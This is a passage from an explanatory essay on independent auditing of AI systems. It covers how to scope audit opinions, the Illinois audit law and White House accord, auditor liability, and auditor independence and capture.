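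| Population | The service works as well for nurses as for warehouse workers |
| Criteria | "Fair" means whatever the reader considers fair |
| Untested parts | The auditor examined the interview recordings too |
| Uncertainty | 90% in the sample means 90% overall |
| Expiry | The opinion holds until someone withdraws it |

Suppose a large employer requires the service to advance at least 90% of qualified men and at least 90% of qualified women. The auditor draws 2,000 applications at random and has two recruiters judge them separately, without seeing the service's decisions. Both recruiters consider 220 men and 180 women qualified. The service had advanced 209 of these men and 162 of these women. An auditor who wanted to please the client might write:

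> We audited the recruitment service and found it accurate and fair. It finds more than 90% of qualified applicants and treats men and women alike. Employers can rely on it.

The evidence supports a narrower opinion:

> We examined version 3.1 of the recruitment service, with a cut-off score of 60, as one employer used it for warehouse jobs from January to June 2026. We drew 2,000 of the 40,000 written applications at random. Two recruiters judged them against the published job requirements without knowing the service's decisions. The service advanced 95% of the men whom both recruiters considered qualified (95% confidence interval: 92% to 98%) and 90% of the women (86% to 94%). In our opinion, it met the employer's 90% requirement for men. We could not determine whether it met the requirement for women. We did not test other jobs or the scoring of interview recordings, and we do not know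 how rejected applicants would have performed at work. This opinion expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the model, the cut-off score, the job requirements or the mix of applicants changes materially.

The first opinion has some basis. The service advanced 371 of the 400 qualified applicants, or 93%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is just above 90%. But the total doesn't show how uncertain the result for women is. The 5-point gap between men and women has a margin of error of 5.2 points, so it could be due to chance, but that isn't evidence that the service treats them alike. If the true rate for women were 92%, the auditor would need about 700 qualified women in the sample to have a 50% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 90%.

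Someone has to watch for the changes listed in the expiry clause. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates lapse or drop to a lower level automatically after a material change, but notes that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be to count as material. A fixed retest date is simpler. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the AICPA and a company called AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But a service that changes weekly could still go through a dozen versions between tests.

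### When the auditor should not conclude

Financial auditors have three alternatives to a clean opinion. They give a qualified opinion if the accounts are fair except for a specific problem, and an adverse opinion if the accounts as a whole are wrong. They disclaim an opinion if missing evidence could change their judgment of the accounts as a whole.

The result for women resembles a qualification, because the rest of the opinion is still useful without it. If the vendor had refused to hand over its log, the auditor could not have drawn a random sample and should have disclaimed an opinion. If a developer asks an auditor to certify that a frontier model is "safe", the auditor should decline unless the parties can agree on a more precise claim.

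*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cites accounting standards as precedent. But under those standards, an auditor who lacks evidence normally issues a qualified opinion or a disclaimer rather than finding that the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor can do the same and report the refusal prominently. Readers can then draw their own inference, and the company gains less by refusing.

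### Who requires independent assessment

New York City already requires bias audits and the EU already requires platform audits, but these cover particular uses of algorithms. Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Measure | Independent assessment | Criteria |
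|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The law's requirements, including compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
| Frontier AI laws of California and New York | No audit required | Developers assess their own risks and publish information |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required, but auditors must register | Working groups are to develop audit standards |
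| Virginia HB 797 | No audit required; a commission studies licences for auditors | None yet |
| White House accord | Six companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; voluntary | Whether the company's own controls work |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from disclosure to verification, since California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on what developers report about themselves. The information on the other California measures and the Virginia study comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification but is not law.

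#### What an Illinois audit will cover

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

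The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Most of this is a process audit. Developers write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous. They have to publish these frameworks and explain how they take account of recognised standards, so outsiders can criticise a lax threshold. But developers still have a reason to set lax thresholds, because a company that breaks a strict threshold could get a worse report than one that keeps to a lax one.

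#### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

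The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

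### The expectation gap and liability

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors conclude. The accord is already creating one. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Many people would take this to mean that someone outside the company watches the models and warns of danger. The accord only requires an assessment of whether the company's controls work.

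Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

Readers who rely on a wrong opinion may have no claim against the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that auditors had certified for a borrower that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the auditors were not liable to the lender for mere negligence, because a slip could otherwise expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. Courts elsewhere have set different limits, but someone whom a recruitment service wrongly rejected has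 even less connection to the auditor than that lender had. In Illinois, the penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers.

Unlimited liability could drive auditors out of the market or make them qualify every sentence, but without any liability they would risk little by giving a careless opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed so that victims can still hold someone responsible. This protection would require best practices specific enough for a court to apply.

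The Transparency Coalition relies partly on reputation to keep auditors honest. It points out that the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company. But Enron's bankruptcy made the error impossible to overlook. If an auditor wrongly approves a service that rejects good applicants, nobody may ever find out, so the auditor's reputation is at much less risk.

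### Whether to make audits mandatory now

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that voluntary ones leave the choice to the companies with the most to hide. Local Law 144 shows what can happen when employers have discretion over whether a law applies to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that disclosure alone is not enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Cost is a weak objection for large developers, because a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The law's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the threat of a first fine might not persuade a company to pay for a thorough audit.

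People who would rather wait can cite the same paper, which acknowledges that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team and cannot audit a role it does not cover. A law passed too early could make immature methods permanent or falsely reassure the public. The Trump administration has a broader objection. Levi and colleagues note that it opposes any state law that regulates AI developers.

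No auditor could honestly certify today that a model is safe, so there is a strong case for waiting to require such certification. There is much less reason to wait before requiring auditors to check whether a developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules, since they can do this with existing methods. Illinois mostly requires this second kind of audit and gives developers about 18 months to prepare. Waiting would also delay the experience that auditors need to improve their methods.

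#### Who pays the auditor

The Illinois law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. It forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends urgent research into other ways of paying, and at AAL-3 it would require someone other than the auditee to pay. The Illinois agency that administers the law can already charge large developers fees to cover its costs. A state could use a similar levy to pay auditors it selects.

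The small number of frontier developers makes independence harder still. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm whose only clients were the six signatories of the accord would get an average of about 17% of its fees from each. To meet either limit, it would have to find other work, which could not include consulting for the companies it audits.

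Close contact can also compromise an auditor. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". She expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Chiodo fears that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

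Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all. Auditors can talk to staff without working alongside them for years, for example if audit teams rotate and a waiting period applies before anyone moves between the auditor and the company. However, each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch while those systems keep changing.
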